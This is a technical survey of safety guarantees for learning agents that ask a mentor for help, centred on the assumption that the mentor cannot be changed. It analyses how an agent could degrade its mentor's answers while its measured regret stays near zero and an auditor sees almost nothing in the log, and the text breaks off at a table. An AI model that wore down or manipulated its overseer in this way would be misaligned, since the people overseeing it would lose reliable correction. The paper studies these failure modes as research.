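# The fixed-mentor assumption in safety theorems for agents that ask for help

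## What do these theorems promise, and in what sense is the mentor fixed?

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by acting. At each step the agent observes its situation, takes an action and receives a numerical reward, and it tries to maximize its total reward. Much of the theory consists of guarantees, which are proofs that an agent built in a certain way will, in the long run, do nearly as well as some good way of behaving. Since 2019, several researchers have proved guarantees for agents in settings where one mistake can be irreversible, provided the agent can ask for help. The helper, called a mentor (or an advisor or demonstrator in some papers), is either a human operator or a program that people already trust. A step at which the agent asks for help is called a query, and the mentor responds by showing the agent an action or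 taking it on the agent's behalf.

Most of these theorems assume that nothing the agent does can change the rule the mentor uses to answer. The strength of this assumption depends a good deal on the kind of rule.

### Why trial and error cannot be safe

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) reduces the difficulty to a problem called "Heaven or Hell". The agent has two actions. One leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and the agent cannot tell which is which from anything it can observe beforehand.

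*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) gives an exact version of the impossibility argument. In one world, action *a* keeps the agent where it is and gives a reward of 1 at every step, while action *b* moves it to a state where the reward is 0 forever. In a second world, the two actions are swapped. Both worlds look the same before the first action, so any algorithm picks *a* with the same probability *p* in both. Its first action therefore traps it in the zero-reward state with probability 1 − *p* in the first world and *p* in the second. At least one of these probabilities is a half or more, so for any algorithm, the expected loss grows in proportion to the length of the run in at least one of the two worlds.

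Most learning theory avoids the problem of irreversible mistakes by assuming either that every mistake is recoverable or that someone resets the agent to its starting point every so often. A less obvious way to avoid it is to score the agent only from its current state. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues point out that an agent already in Hell then counts as a success, because all its remaining actions are equally bad.

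In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) studied agents guaranteed to eventually behave optimally in any computable environment. They proved that, given an assumption about the true environment, such an agent ends up "destroyed" or "incapacitated" with probability 1, because it has to try everything to be sure it misses nothing. Their alternative, an agent called Mentee, leaves exploration to a mentor and aims only to approach the mentor's performance.

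An agent can solve the Heaven or Hell problem with a single query to a mentor who knows the way, because it finds out what to do without first doing the wrong thing. But the agent then depends on the mentor, and *Learning When Not to Learn* (Plaut, 2025) notes that a capable mentor can be costly or impractical at scale. The paper replaces the mentor with an option to abstain, but the agent has no safe way to explore if every input is far from anything familiar.

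### What the guarantees say

The vocabulary is easier to remember with an example, such as a program that sets drug doses on a hospital ward and can consult a pharmacist.

The *state* is the part of the present situation that affects what happens next, which here is the current patient's chart. The *history* is the record of all past actions, observations and rewards, which here is the complete log since the program was switched on. Two very different logs can end with identical charts. A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions, possibly with some randomness, such as "halve the dose when kidney function is poor".

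*Regret* is how far an agent's performance falls short of a reference policy's, usually the mentor's. If the pharmacist alone would have treated 95 of 100 patients successfully and the program treats 90, its regret is 5. A *trap* is a state from which lost value can never be recovered, such as when an overdose has destroyed a patient's kidneys. Under Kosoy's formal test, an action is unsafe if taking it lowers the best value still attainable in the very long run, even if the next few rewards look good.

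*Realizability* is the assumption that the true mentor rule is among those the agent considers possible. It fails if a program considers only rules based on weight and kidney function but the pharmacist also looks at age. Its form varies between theorems. Kosoy's agent starts from a finite list of joint hypotheses about the world and the advisor. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues give their agent a known class of policies, possibly infinite but simple enough to learn.

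With these words the three promises are short to state.

Low regret means that the average shortfall per step goes to zero as the number of steps *T* grows, or equivalently, that total regret is sublinear in *T*.

Few queries means the same for requests: their number is also sublinear, so the agent gradually becomes self-sufficient. The two promises have to come together. An agent that asked at every step would normally match its mentor and relieve nobody of any work, and one that never asked would be back in front of Heaven and Hell. (Kosoy's setting is an exception to the first half. There the advisor must avoid traps but need pick an optimal action only with some small probability, while regret compares the agent with the *optimal* policy. Constant asking can therefore fail, and the agent has to outgrow its advisor.)

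The remaining promise is that the agent will avoid catastrophe, which low average regret does not guarantee. A typical bound in ordinary online learning lets total regret grow like the square root of the number of steps. Over 10,000 steps, that allows on the order of 100 mistakes, or one per cent, which is acceptable for spelling suggestions but not when a single mistake could kill a patient. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, therefore define the payoff at each step as the probability of avoiding catastrophe at that step. The product of the payoffs is the probability of avoiding catastrophe over the whole run, and they require the agent's *total* shortfall against the mentor on this measure to go to zero.

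Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, state the promise differently. Their pessimistic agent picks the policy with the best worst case over the world-models it still finds plausible. If an event in a broad class has never happened, a sufficiently pessimistic agent will, with high probability, not be the first to cause it, even if the designers cannot describe the event. The mentor may still cause it.

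Both versions of the safety promise are relative to the mentor. If the pharmacist would have given the fatal dose, an agent that gives it after asking still meets the guarantee. Plaut, Zhu and Russell say their bound means little unless the mentor is almost always safe, and they suggest that where no such mentor exists, it may be better to avoid the application. The value of the guarantee therefore depends on the quality of the mentor's answers, so it matters whether the agent can change them.

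### Three ways to model a mentor

The most restrictive model is a mentor fixed by state, whose answer is a function π(*s*) of the current state alone, chosen before the agent starts. On the ward, the same chart gets the same answer on day 1 and day 1,000, whatever the program has done in between. Plaut, Zhu and Russell write that the mentor "has a fixed policy" from inputs to actions, and Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues have the mentor's policy "chosen upfront". Kosoy's advisor may randomize, but the probabilities depend only on the state. In these models, the agent's actions can change which states come up, and hence which questions it will have to ask, but not the answer to any given question.

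An online write-up of the delegative approach, *more precise regret bound for drl*, is less strict about the advisor being fixed. The advisor's policy depends on the history and has to be sensible only while the state stays within a set of "uncorrupt" states, so the advisor could go wrong outside that set.

A mentor fixed by history answers according to a function π(*h*) of the entire record. Cohen and Hutter use this model, as does *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026), whose agent can have several mentors and hands control to one whenever its own expected value drops too low. Suppose the pharmacist checks every proposed dose closely at first and, after twenty days without incident, approves routine ones without a close check. One could write that rule down in full before the program's first day, and it never changes. Yet the same chart gets a careful answer on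 day 1 and a careless one on day 30 because of how the program behaved in the meantime.

So "fixed" in this model means only that the function from records to answers exists in advance. The mentor's answers can still depend in any way on what the agent has done. Cohen and Hutter require only that the mentor's policy belong to a countable set to which the agent's prior gives positive weight. A mentor whom the agent has flattered, worn down or misled can meet that requirement, provided the causes show up in the record.

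In both works, a history is a string of actions, observations and rewards. It does not record who chose each action, so the program's calls for help do not always show up in it. A pharmacist who gives the program short answers after the tenth call of the morning does not strictly fit the model, because neither the mentor's rule nor the environment takes the calls as an input. Covering this case would require adding the calls to the history. That looks easy, but it changes the objects the proofs are about, so someone would have to check that the proofs still hold.

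In the most permissive model, an adversary chooses the answers step by step. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues begin from a general framework of this kind, in which at each step an adversary looks at the history, including earlier queries and their results, and picks both the next state and the "correct" action. Formally, these choices are also a function of the history, but the learner can assume less about that function. Cohen and Hutter's agent starts with some belief in the true mentor rule, whereas a bound against an adversary has to hold even for the most damaging function possible.

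Such a bound is modest because it only compares the learner with the best single policy in a class, scored on the same states and answers. If the adversary's answers are coin flips, even the best policy is wrong half the time, so a learner with low regret can be wrong about as often. To get bounds strong enough for their main theorem, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues also assume realizability, meaning that some policy in the class agrees with every answer given. Their policies map states to actions, so the mentor must give the same answer whenever a state recurs, and is once again fixed by state.

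A similar limit applies to assistance games, in which a human and an assistant act together but only the human knows the goal. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026), the adversary is "nature" rather than a mentor. If nature can adapt to the players' actions, then in some games every learning algorithm has regret proportional to *T*. With three or more possible preferences and only two human actions, the loss can be at least a sixth of a point per step. The paper then assumes an adversary "oblivious" to the players' actions.

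### How an agent can influence its mentor

An influenced mentor is one whose answers would be different if the agent had acted differently earlier. A mentor can change over time without being influenced. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) drops the usual assumption of a constant expert and lets accuracy vary with the expert's position in a sequence of cases. Accuracy might fall over a morning and recover after lunch, for example, but in the basic model it would do so in the same way whatever the learner did.

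There are three main channels.

One is the agent's own behavior, which changes both the world in which the mentor must answer and what the mentor believes about the agent. After a hundred good doses, the pharmacist may become less careful, and an unusual combination of earlier prescriptions may leave a patient in a condition the pharmacist has never had to treat. Ebtekar and Cohen raise the second possibility. Their safety result requires mentors who never cause the bad event, and they call for study of how feasible that is "even as each mentor inherits the past actions of other policies".

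What the agent asks, and how often, could also affect the mentor's answers. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) studies a system that passes difficult cases from a language model to human experts with limited capacity. Each case passed on adds to the congestion, so a query made to learn something also changes the future state of the system. The mentor's answers need not get worse in that model, but a tired or hurried person's might. The choice of questions could matter too, since a pharmacist who hears only about strange cases may start to see ordinary ones as strange.

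The last channel is the mentor's loss of practice on questions the agent stops asking. A pharmacist who has not worked out a routine dose for two years may no longer do it well. The theorems guarantee that the rate of queries falls towards zero, so if lack of practice does degrade a mentor, an agent that meets this guarantee will cause that degradation.

By definition, none of the three channels can affect a mentor fixed by state. The agent's actions can affect a mentor fixed by history, but asking or not asking can affect it only if the history includes the queries. An adversary can imitate any of the three channels.

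The table lists the main theorems. "Sublinear" means growing more slowly than the length of the run or, for Kosoy, the planning horizon.

| Work | Year | Kind of guarantee | Sense in which the mentor is fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kosoy | 2019 | Sublinear regret against the optimal policy; sublinear queries | By state, possibly with random answers |
| Cohen and Hutter | 2020 | Value at least the mentor's in the limit; probability of a query goes to 0; with high probability, no unprecedented event unless the mentor acts | By history |
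| Plaut, Zhu and Russell | 2024 | Total shortfall in the chance of avoiding catastrophe, against the mentor, goes to 0; sublinear queries | By state, though inputs and payoffs may adapt to the agent |
| Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, first step of the proof | 2025 | Bounded regret against the best single policy in a class, on a limited budget of queries | Not fixed: an adversary chooses each answer |
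| Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, main theorem | 2025 | Sublinear regret against the mentor and sublinear queries, with traps and infinitely many states | By state |
| Ebtekar and Cohen | 2026 | Sublinear regret against the best of several mentors; vanishing rate of queries; the agent is never the first to trigger a sufficiently simple event | By history |

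## How can an agent have no regret and still have made its mentor worse?

An agent's regret against a mentor depends on which situations the mentor is placed in. The mentor can be placed in the situations the agent actually reached, or can act alone from the first step. These two choices can give enormously different results, and the mentor's reactions to the agent can account for nearly all of the difference.

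### Two ways to measure a shortfall

Let *h*ₜ be the agent's history up to and including the situation at step *t*, *a*ₜ the agent's action, *r*(*h*, *a*) the expected reward for that action, and π the mentor's rule. Over *T* steps, the regret along the agent's own path is

R_path = E[ Σₜ ( *r*(*h*ₜ, π(*h*ₜ)) − *r*(*h*ₜ, *a*ₜ) ) ].

At each step, this formula replaces only the agent's current action with the mentor's, then returns to the history the agent actually produced. It treats whatever the agent did earlier as given.

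For policy regret, let *g*ₜ be the history at step *t* in a separate run in which the mentor chose every action. Then

R_policy = E[ Σₜ *r*(*g*ₜ, π(*g*ₜ)) ] − E[ Σₜ *r*(*h*ₜ, *a*ₜ) ].

Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues use policy regret and R_path in different parts of one proof, and connect them by adding and subtracting what the mentor's choices would have earned along the agent's path. Policy regret equals R_path plus a remainder they call state-based regret. This remainder measures how much worse the agent's situations are than the mentor's, with the mentor choosing the actions in both. If the mentor's answers depend only on the state, the remainder can be large only because the agent has reached worse states of the world. If the agent can influence the mentor, the remainder also includes any decline in the mentor's answers.

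### A careful mentor who picks up a shortcut

Suppose there are two actions, a careful one that earns 0.9 a step and a shortcut that earns 0.5. The mentor takes the careful action until the agent first takes the shortcut, and always takes the shortcut after that. This mentor's policy is a fixed function of the history.

The agent takes the shortcut at step 1 and copies the mentor for the remaining 999 steps. At step 1 the mentor would have earned 0.9 and the agent earns 0.5, a shortfall of 0.4. From step 2 on, the mentor's answer is the shortcut, so the agent copies it and the shortfall is zero. The regret along the agent's own path is therefore 0.4 after 1,000 steps, or 0.0004 per step.

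A mentor acting alone would never have seen a shortcut and would have collected 900. The agent collected 500, so its policy regret is 400. As the run gets longer, R_path stays at 0.4 while policy regret grows by 0.4 each step.

The example looks worse if the numbers are chances of survival. Suppose the careful action is perfectly safe and the shortcut carries a 1 per cent risk of catastrophe, so the chance of surviving a step is 1 with the careful action and 0.99 with the shortcut.

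| Who chooses, and in which situations | Total reward over 1,000 steps | Chance of surviving 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| The mentor, acting alone from the start | 900 | 1 |
| The mentor, in the situations the agent reached | 500.4 | 0.0000436 |
| The agent | 500 | 0.0000432 |

Regret along the agent's own path compares the last two rows, and policy regret compares the top row with the bottom one. Measured in logarithms, as is common for products of probabilities, the survival shortfall along the agent's path is log 1 − log 0.99, or about 0.01, even though the agent has about 4 chances in 100,000 of surviving the run. Subtracting the products directly gives an even smaller regret, about 0.0000004, because both survival chances are close to zero.

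A shortfall of 0.01 would not satisfy the strictest safety guarantee, which requires the *total* shortfall to go to zero as runs get longer. An agent that met this guarantee could only rarely take an action with an immediate shortfall of 0.01. But the action that changes the mentor need not have any immediate shortfall. If the shortcut is harmless at step 1 and risky only afterwards, the regret along the agent's path is exactly zero, yet the chance of survival is still about 0.00004.

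The only lasting damage in this example is to the mentor's answers. The careful action still earns 0.9 at step 2 and at step 900. An agent that ignored the mentor from step 2 onwards and acted carefully would end with a policy regret of only 0.4, and along its own path it would beat the mentor by 399.2. But an agent that relies on the mentor to tell it which action is good has no obvious way to detect the damage, and it loses more the more faithfully it copies the mentor.

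The damage would also be hard to spot from outside. An auditor who compared the log with the mentor's answers at the time would find one discrepancy in 1,000 steps, and one who reviewed it later with the changed mentor might find none. Policy regret depends on a run that never took place, so it can't be determined from the log.

### Learning against an opponent who remembers

The distinction comes from online learning. In *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012) argued that the usual definition of regret loses much of its meaning when the adversary reacts to the learner. They studied bandit problems, in which a learner repeatedly picks an action and sees only the loss from that action. Their adversary prepares every loss function in advance, but each function takes the learner's whole sequence of actions as input. The adversary is therefore fixed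 in the same sense as a mentor fixed by history.

Regret in this setting is usually measured along the learner's own path, against the best constant action instead of a mentor. As Arora, Dekel and Tewari point out, this reference is strange. It is the loss of a player who secretly plays a different sequence of actions while the adversary keeps reacting to the original one, and no player could be in that position.

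They also note that a learner can keep this kind of regret low by "learning how to make its competitors look bad". Suppose the adversary reacts to some action by making every option in the next round as bad as possible. An algorithm that keeps repeating that action suffers the maximum loss, but so does every alternative, so its regret stays constant.

The same problem arises with the careful/shortcut mentor. An agent that never consults anyone and takes the shortcut at every step would accumulate a regret of 400 along its own path against a mentor who stayed careful. Against this mentor its regret is 0.4, the same as for the agent that copied, so designers who selected agents by regret would have no reason to reject it.

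Policy regret closes this loophole, but no learner can keep it low against every adversary. Arora, Dekel and Tewari prove this by constructing an adversary for any given learner. The learner must pick some action *y* in round 1 with a positive probability *p*. The adversary sets the loss to 0 in round 1. From round 2 onwards, it sets the loss to 1 in every round if the learner's first action was *y*, and to 0 otherwise. Over *T* rounds, the learner's expected loss is *p*(*T* − 1), while repeating any other action from the start would have given a loss of 0. With two actions, the adversary can choose *y* so that *p* is at least a half. The learner's ordinary regret is still zero, because the loss in each round doesn't depend on the action taken in that round.

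The argument closely resembles the one about Heaven and Hell, except that the trap is in the adversary's memory. The adversary can also create this trap without relying on a single grudge. Against EXP3, a standard bandit algorithm, it can use the record to calculate the probability that the algorithm will choose each action, then set the action's loss equal to that probability. This pushes EXP3 towards choosing at random, so it loses a constant amount per round, whereas a player who stuck to one action would lose little.

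The situation improves if the adversary's memory is bounded, meaning that each loss depends only on the current action and the *m* actions before it. Arora, Dekel and Tewari convert any ordinary bandit algorithm into one with low policy regret by dividing the run into blocks of τ rounds, with τ larger than *m*. The algorithm picks one action per block, repeats it throughout, and learns only the average loss at the end. After the first *m* rounds of a block, the adversary remembers only the current action, so the losses are the same as if the learner had played that action from the beginning of the run.

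If the original algorithm has regret *R*(*J*) over *J* rounds, the new one has policy regret of at most

τ · *R*(*T*/τ) + *Tm*/τ + τ.

The first term reflects slower learning, since the algorithm now updates only *T*/τ times. The middle term covers the *m* rounds at the start of each block in which the adversary is still reacting to the previous action, and the last covers an incomplete block at the end. Longer blocks raise the first term and lower the middle one. For EXP3, whose ordinary regret grows like √*T*, the best block length is of order *T*^(1/3), which gives policy regret of order *T*^(2/3). Both rates are sublinear, but over a million rounds, ignoring constants, the adversary's reactions raise the regret from 1,000 to 10,000.

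Arora, Dekel and Tewari did not know whether their rate could be improved. In *Bandits with Switching Costs*, Dekel, Ding and colleagues (2013) proved that *T*^(2/3) is the best possible rate for bandits against adversaries with bounded memory, up to logarithmic factors. Cesa-Bianchi, Dekel and Shamir (2013), in *Online Learning with Switching Costs and Other Adaptive Adversaries*, found that if losses may drift over time, such an adversary can force the same rate even on a learner that sees the loss of every action. *Optimal Bandits with Switching Costs* (2026) refines the logarithmic factors for the special case in which the learner incurs an extra loss whenever it changes action, giving a rate of (*T*/log *T*)^(2/3), slightly below the earlier *T*^(2/3).

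### Does asking for help get around the impossibility?

A bandit learner learns about an action only by taking it, but an agent with a mentor can ask first. In the careful/shortcut example, a query at step 1 returns the careful action, the agent takes it, and the mentor never gets worse. An agent that asks at every step and follows the answers produces the same history as the mentor acting alone. Its policy regret is therefore zero however long the mentor's memory is, as long as asking does not affect the answers. So the impossibility result does not apply to agents with unlimited queries.

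The safety theorems, however, also guarantee that queries become rare. A variant of the first-round adversary shows how an agent that rarely asks can go wrong. Suppose there are two actions, each earning 0.9. At one secret step in the first half of the run, one of them is sensitive. If the agent takes it, the mentor becomes permanently careless and every later reward drops to 0.5, just as all patients might suffer if the pharmacist stopped checking prescriptions. The mentor would avoid the sensitive action. At every other step the mentor chooses by a coin flip made in advance, so earlier answers do not help the agent find the secret step or the right action there.

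If the agent makes *Q* queries on average, the chance that one of them falls on the secret step is at most 2*Q*/*T*. Without a query, the agent takes the sensitive action half the time and then loses 0.4 on each of at least *T*/2 steps. Its expected policy regret is therefore at least

½ · (1 − 2*Q*/*T*) · 0.4 · *T*/2 = 0.1 · (*T* − 2*Q*).

With 1,000 steps and 100 queries, the regret is 80. If the number of queries *Q* grows sublinearly in the number of steps *T*, this regret grows in proportion to *T*. But the regret along the agent's own path is zero for every agent, because both actions earn the same at any given step.

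This mentor is unusually hard to learn from, and an agent that rarely asks for help can fail with such a mentor even if it has no influence on the mentor. Plaut, Zhu and Russell proved that if the mentor's fixed rule can be arbitrarily complicated, any algorithm that makes a sublinear number of queries has arbitrarily poor regret in the worst case. This holds even under local generalization, the assumption that the mentor's answer in one state is nearly as good in a similar state. Their positive result assumes a limit on how complicated the rule can be, which lets the agent ask only about unfamiliar inputs.

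If the agent can influence its mentor, it also has to recognize the steps at which its action could change the mentor, and these may look familiar. The pharmacist might lose the habit of checking because the program took a small liberty with a routine prescription. The program would not have asked about that prescription because it was routine.

Asking the mentor also doesn't help if the questions themselves make the mentor worse. Suppose the mentor answers the first 100 questions carefully, then wears out and recommends the shortcut from then on. An agent that asks at all 1,000 steps and always obeys has zero regret along its own path. But it earns 540, and the mentor acting alone would have earned 900, so its policy regret is 360. An agent that asked once, learned the careful action and repeated it would have no regret of either kind.

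### Later work on opponents and partners who react

Low policy regret does not imply low ordinary regret, although policy regret seems the harder standard. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (Arora, Dinitz and colleagues, 2018) shows this with a simple game. A player whose last two actions were the same earns ½ for repeating that action and 1 for changing it. If the last two actions differ, the player earns nothing that round, whichever action it takes. Always repeating the same action earns ½ a round, and no strategy does better over a long run. But changing would have earned 1 in each round, so this player's ordinary regret grows linearly. Conversely, any player with low ordinary regret in this game must earn very little, and so has linear policy regret.

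They also proved that the conflict disappears if both sides use ordinary no-regret algorithms that are *stable*, meaning that a change in the opponent's last few actions changes the algorithm's behavior only slightly. This result is less reassuring for gradual relationships between an agent and a mentor than it sounds, because their version of policy regret replaces only the player's most recent *m* actions and keeps everything older. In the careful/shortcut example, the comparison would soon keep the shortcut from step 1 and treat the mentor's decline as given.

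An adversary that never forgives may seem a poor model of a helpful person, so *On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies* (Loftin and Oliehoek, 2022) studies forgiving partners. With such a partner, if the learner keeps to any one action for good, that action eventually earns the same average payoff whatever happened before. In a game where both sides score 1 for choosing the same of *N* actions and 0 otherwise, every learning algorithm still has some forgiving partner against which it earns less than it would have by always playing the best single action. The average shortfall per step can come arbitrarily close to ½ when *N* is large.

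The partner exploits the learner's ignorance of how long forgiveness will take. If the learner eventually settles on one action, the partner chooses at random until that has very probably happened, and is then ready to cooperate only on an action the learner is unlikely to have settled on. If the learner keeps exploring, the partner predicts how long it will stay with each action and would start cooperating only after that. Such a partner has to be designed for a known algorithm, and in some cases no computer program could carry out its strategy, so Loftin and Oliehoek suggest studying partners who adapt only when it serves the shared goal. The result is still evidence against the idea that a mentor's eventual recovery is enough, since the agent also needs some limit on how long recovery takes.

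Research on policy regret has since moved from single repeated choices to reinforcement learning. In *Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries*, Nguyen-Tang and Arora (2024) studied an opponent who reacts to the policies a learner used in earlier episodes. Policy regret is again linear if the opponent's memory is unlimited. Even if the memory is bounded and the response rule never changes, regret can grow linearly until the number of episodes approaches the number of possible policies. With two actions, ten states and ten steps per episode, there are 2¹⁰⁰ policies, or about 10³⁰. They obtained regret of order √*T* by also requiring the opponent to respond similarly to similar policies, a condition they call consistency.

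*Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (Arora, 2026) achieves the same order of regret when the learner sees only part of the state, and proves that no algorithm can achieve a better one. The algorithm keeps the same policy for many episodes and discards the data from the first few, while the opponent is still adjusting. It changes policy early if the data contradict its model. The approach extends to opponents whose memory is unlimited but fades geometrically.

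These algorithms try out policies to learn how an opponent reacts. This does no lasting harm because every episode starts afresh and the opponent's reaction to a discarded policy wears off. An agent that faces traps and a mentor with a long memory can't rely on either condition.

Bounded memory can also be weaker protection than it sounds. Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues (2026) proved in *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* that when all players respond to the history of play, low policy regret can be impossible even if everyone remembers only one round. The players' actions can carry information from each round to the next. For example, a mentor who repeats whatever was done at the previous step has a memory of one step, but if the agent takes one shortcut and copies the mentor from then on, both will repeat the shortcut forever.

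Liu and colleagues instead require the past's influence on the mentor to fade exponentially. If two histories share their last *L* steps, the mentor's probability of taking any given action may differ between them by a factor of at most 1/(1 − γ^(*L*+1)), for some constant γ below 1. With γ = ½ and nine shared steps, the probabilities can differ by at most about 0.1 per cent. Even if the histories have no steps in common, they can differ by at most a factor of two. A mentor who meets this condition may become less careful after a shortcut, but cannot go from always taking the careful action to never taking it.

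## Where does the proof of avoiding catastrophe by asking for help need a fixed mentor?

Liu and colleagues' condition lets the past influence a mentor as long as the influence fades. Two papers on asking for help allow no such influence, because both assume that the current state alone determines what the mentor does. Plaut, Zhu and Russell presented the first, on avoiding catastrophe, at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2025. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues extended it to earning reward in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* in 2026.

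The agent in these papers learns only from the mentor's answers. If those answers changed during the run, parts of the proof would still work, but three steps would fail: the count of the agent's mistakes, the reuse of stored answers, and the comparison between the agent's run and the mentor's.

### How the agent decides whether to ask

A state in these papers is a list of *n* numbers, such as a patient's age, weight and kidney function, or equivalently a point in *n*-dimensional space. States are similar if their points are close together. At step *t* the agent sees the state *s* and takes an action *a*, and μₜ(*s*, *a*) is the probability that it avoids catastrophe in that step. The agent never sees this probability. Plaut, Zhu and Russell point out that people in the real world see whether a catastrophe happened, not how likely it was.

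Local generalization is what lets the agent apply one answer to many states. If π(*s*) is the mentor's answer in state *s*, the assumption is that for all states *s* and *s*′ and every step *t*,

|μₜ(*s*, π(*s*)) − μₜ(*s*, π(*s*′))| ≤ *L* · ‖*s* − *s*′‖.

The left side is the change in safety from treating patient *s* as the mentor would treat patient *s*′. The right side is the distance between the two patients times a constant *L*. For example, if a doctor can safely ignore a 3 mm spot on an X-ray, ignoring a similar 3.1 mm spot is probably safe. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues reply that if the risk does jump at exactly 3 mm, a good numerical description would place the two spots far apart. The agent doesn't need to know *L*, but it must be able to measure how far a new state is from the ones it has stored.

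The agent combines a store of past answers with an ordinary online learning algorithm, called the default learner. The default learner works with a class of possible mentor rules and gives a rule less weight each time it disagrees with the mentor. Each step goes as follows.

1. The default learner proposes an action.
2. The agent searches its store for the nearest state in which the mentor chose *that same action*.
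3. If this state is more than a distance ε away, the agent asks the mentor, takes the mentor's action, and stores the state with the answer.
4. If it is within ε, the agent takes the proposed action.

The default learner also needs feedback in familiar states, so at each step the agent makes a random check with probability *k*/*T*, or about *k* checks over *T* steps. The default learner uses the mentor's answer to adjust its trust in each rule, but the agent doesn't add the answer to the store. In a familiar state, the agent takes the proposed action even if the mentor's answer has just contradicted it. This doesn't affect the proof when the mentor is fixed, but it matters when the mentor changes.

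### Why the mentor's rule must be simple

Plaut, Zhu and Russell prove that an agent that rarely asks for help can't be safe with every fixed mentor. In a numerical example of their construction, the state is a single number drawn at random between 0 and 1, and *L* is 1. The range is divided into 30,000 equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe, and a coin flip made in advance decides which. The other action is safe at the edges of the section, but its risk rises to 1 in 60,000 in the middle, the highest that local generalization permits. The mentor knows all the coin flips.

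An answer in one section gives no information about any other, so an agent that makes 1,000 queries in a million steps knows nothing about at least 29 sections in every 30. It has to guess in those sections, and it takes the wrong action about 483,000 times. Each wrong action has an average 1 in 120,000 risk of causing catastrophe, so the agent's chance of surviving the run is about e⁻⁴, or 2 per cent, whereas the mentor would certainly have survived.

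The number of sections has to lie between the number of queries and the number of steps. If there were fewer sections than queries, the agent could ask about them all. If there were a million sections, the wrong actions would be so mild that even an agent that was wrong at every step would have at least a 60 per cent chance of surviving. For any sublinear number of queries, there is a suitable number of sections, and the agent's chance of survival goes to zero as the run gets longer.

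The positive results therefore assume that the mentor's rule belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn. Simplicity has two standard measures. The *VC dimension* of a class is the largest number of states on which its rules can produce every possible pattern of answers. The *Littlestone dimension* is the number of mistakes an adversary can force on the best deterministic learner when some rule in the class is always right. The class of rules with a single cutoff, such as "reduce the dose above age *c*", has a VC dimension of 1, but its Littlestone dimension is infinite because an adversary can keep presenting patients from the shrinking range of ages in which *c* might still lie.

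The guarantee holds if the Littlestone dimension is finite. It also holds if only the VC dimension is finite, provided the adversary has limited control over the next state. The adversary chooses a probability distribution for the next state instead of the state itself, and that distribution cannot make any set of states more than 1/σ times as likely as it is under some fixed baseline distribution.

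A simple class is not enough without local generalization. Plaut, Zhu and Russell show this with a mentor who takes one action inside a short, unknown interval and another action everywhere else, in a world where any departure from the mentor is fatal. An agent that rarely asks will almost certainly make a fatal mistake before it finds the interval. The proof therefore needs the mentor's rule to be simple and to generalize to nearby states. If the agent changes the mentor's answers, there may no longer be a single rule that could meet either condition.

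### How the proof gets from mistakes to reward

Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues prove their guarantee in three stages, which they call reductions because each turns a harder problem into an easier one.

The proof starts with an algorithm that learns the correct answer after every step and has regret *R*(*k*) over *k* steps. One can run this algorithm on just the *k* steps that have random checks. Because the checks are random, its performance on those steps is a fair sample of the whole run, and its regret over *T* steps is at most (*T*/*k*) · *R*(*k*). For a learnable class of dimension *d* that contains the mentor's rule, *R*(*k*) is about *d* log *k*.

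The next stage adds the familiarity check. The default learner sometimes proposes an action that the mentor wouldn't take. If the state is unfamiliar, the agent asks and no harm results. If it is familiar, the mentor chose the same action in some state within ε, so by local generalization the mistake costs at most *L*ε in safety. This gives

total shortfall in safety ≤ *L* · ε · (number of mistakes).

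The query count is the sum of the random checks, the unfamiliar states where the proposal was wrong, and the unfamiliar states where it was right. In the last group, any two states with the same answer must be more than ε apart, since otherwise the later one would have counted as familiar. So if *W* is the largest distance between any two states in the run, this group can contain only about (*W*/ε)ⁿ states for each action.

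A smaller ε reduces the shortfall from each mistake but requires more stored answers, and a larger *k* makes mistakes rarer but requires more checks. Setting ε = *T*^(−1/(*n*+1)) and *k* = *T*^((2*n*+1)/(2*n*+2)) balances these effects. The number of mistakes is then of order *T*^(1/(2*n*+2)), and the number of queries is of order *T*^((2*n*+1)/(2*n*+2)). Multiplying the number of mistakes by ε gives a total shortfall of order *T*^(−1/(2*n*+2)), ignoring logarithms. The same rates hold for regret measured on the product of the survival chances, if no action is ever certain to be fatal.

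Both guarantees hold for every *n*, but they weaken quickly as *n* grows. The table gives the rates for a run of a million steps, omitting constants and logarithms.

| Numbers describing a state (*n*) | Rate for the total shortfall | Its size at a million steps | Rate for queries | Its size at a million steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | *T*^(−1/4) | 0.03 | *T*^(3/4) | 32,000 |
| 2 | *T*^(−1/6) | 0.10 | *T*^(5/6) | 100,000 |
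| 10 | *T*^(−1/22) | 0.53 | *T*^(21/22) | 534,000 |

With ten numbers per patient, the agent would ask for help at about half of all steps. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues describe their bounds as "only barely sublinear" when *n* is large and suggest that an initial set of recorded answers could improve them a good deal.

The last stage derives a reward bound from the safety bound without changing the algorithm. The safety bound holds for every admissible set of payoffs μₜ, since the agent never sees them, so μₜ doesn't have to be a chance of survival. It can be the probability that the next state falls in some set of states *X*, and the proof can use the sets that best reveal a difference between the agent and the mentor. Because the agent's total shortfall is small even then, its states must have nearly the same probability distribution as the states the mentor would have reached alone.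 If the safety shortfall is at most *R*, the expected reward from the agent's states differs from that of the mentor's states by at most *R* at each step, or *TR* over the run. Differences in the actions themselves add at most another *R*. The regret in reward is therefore at most (*T* + 1) · *R*, which is of order *T*^((2*n*+1)/(2*n*+2)), the same as the number of queries.

### What may react to the agent, and what may not

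A good deal may react to the agent in this proof, though less and less from one stage to the next.

| | Learning from random checks | Avoiding catastrophe | Earning reward |
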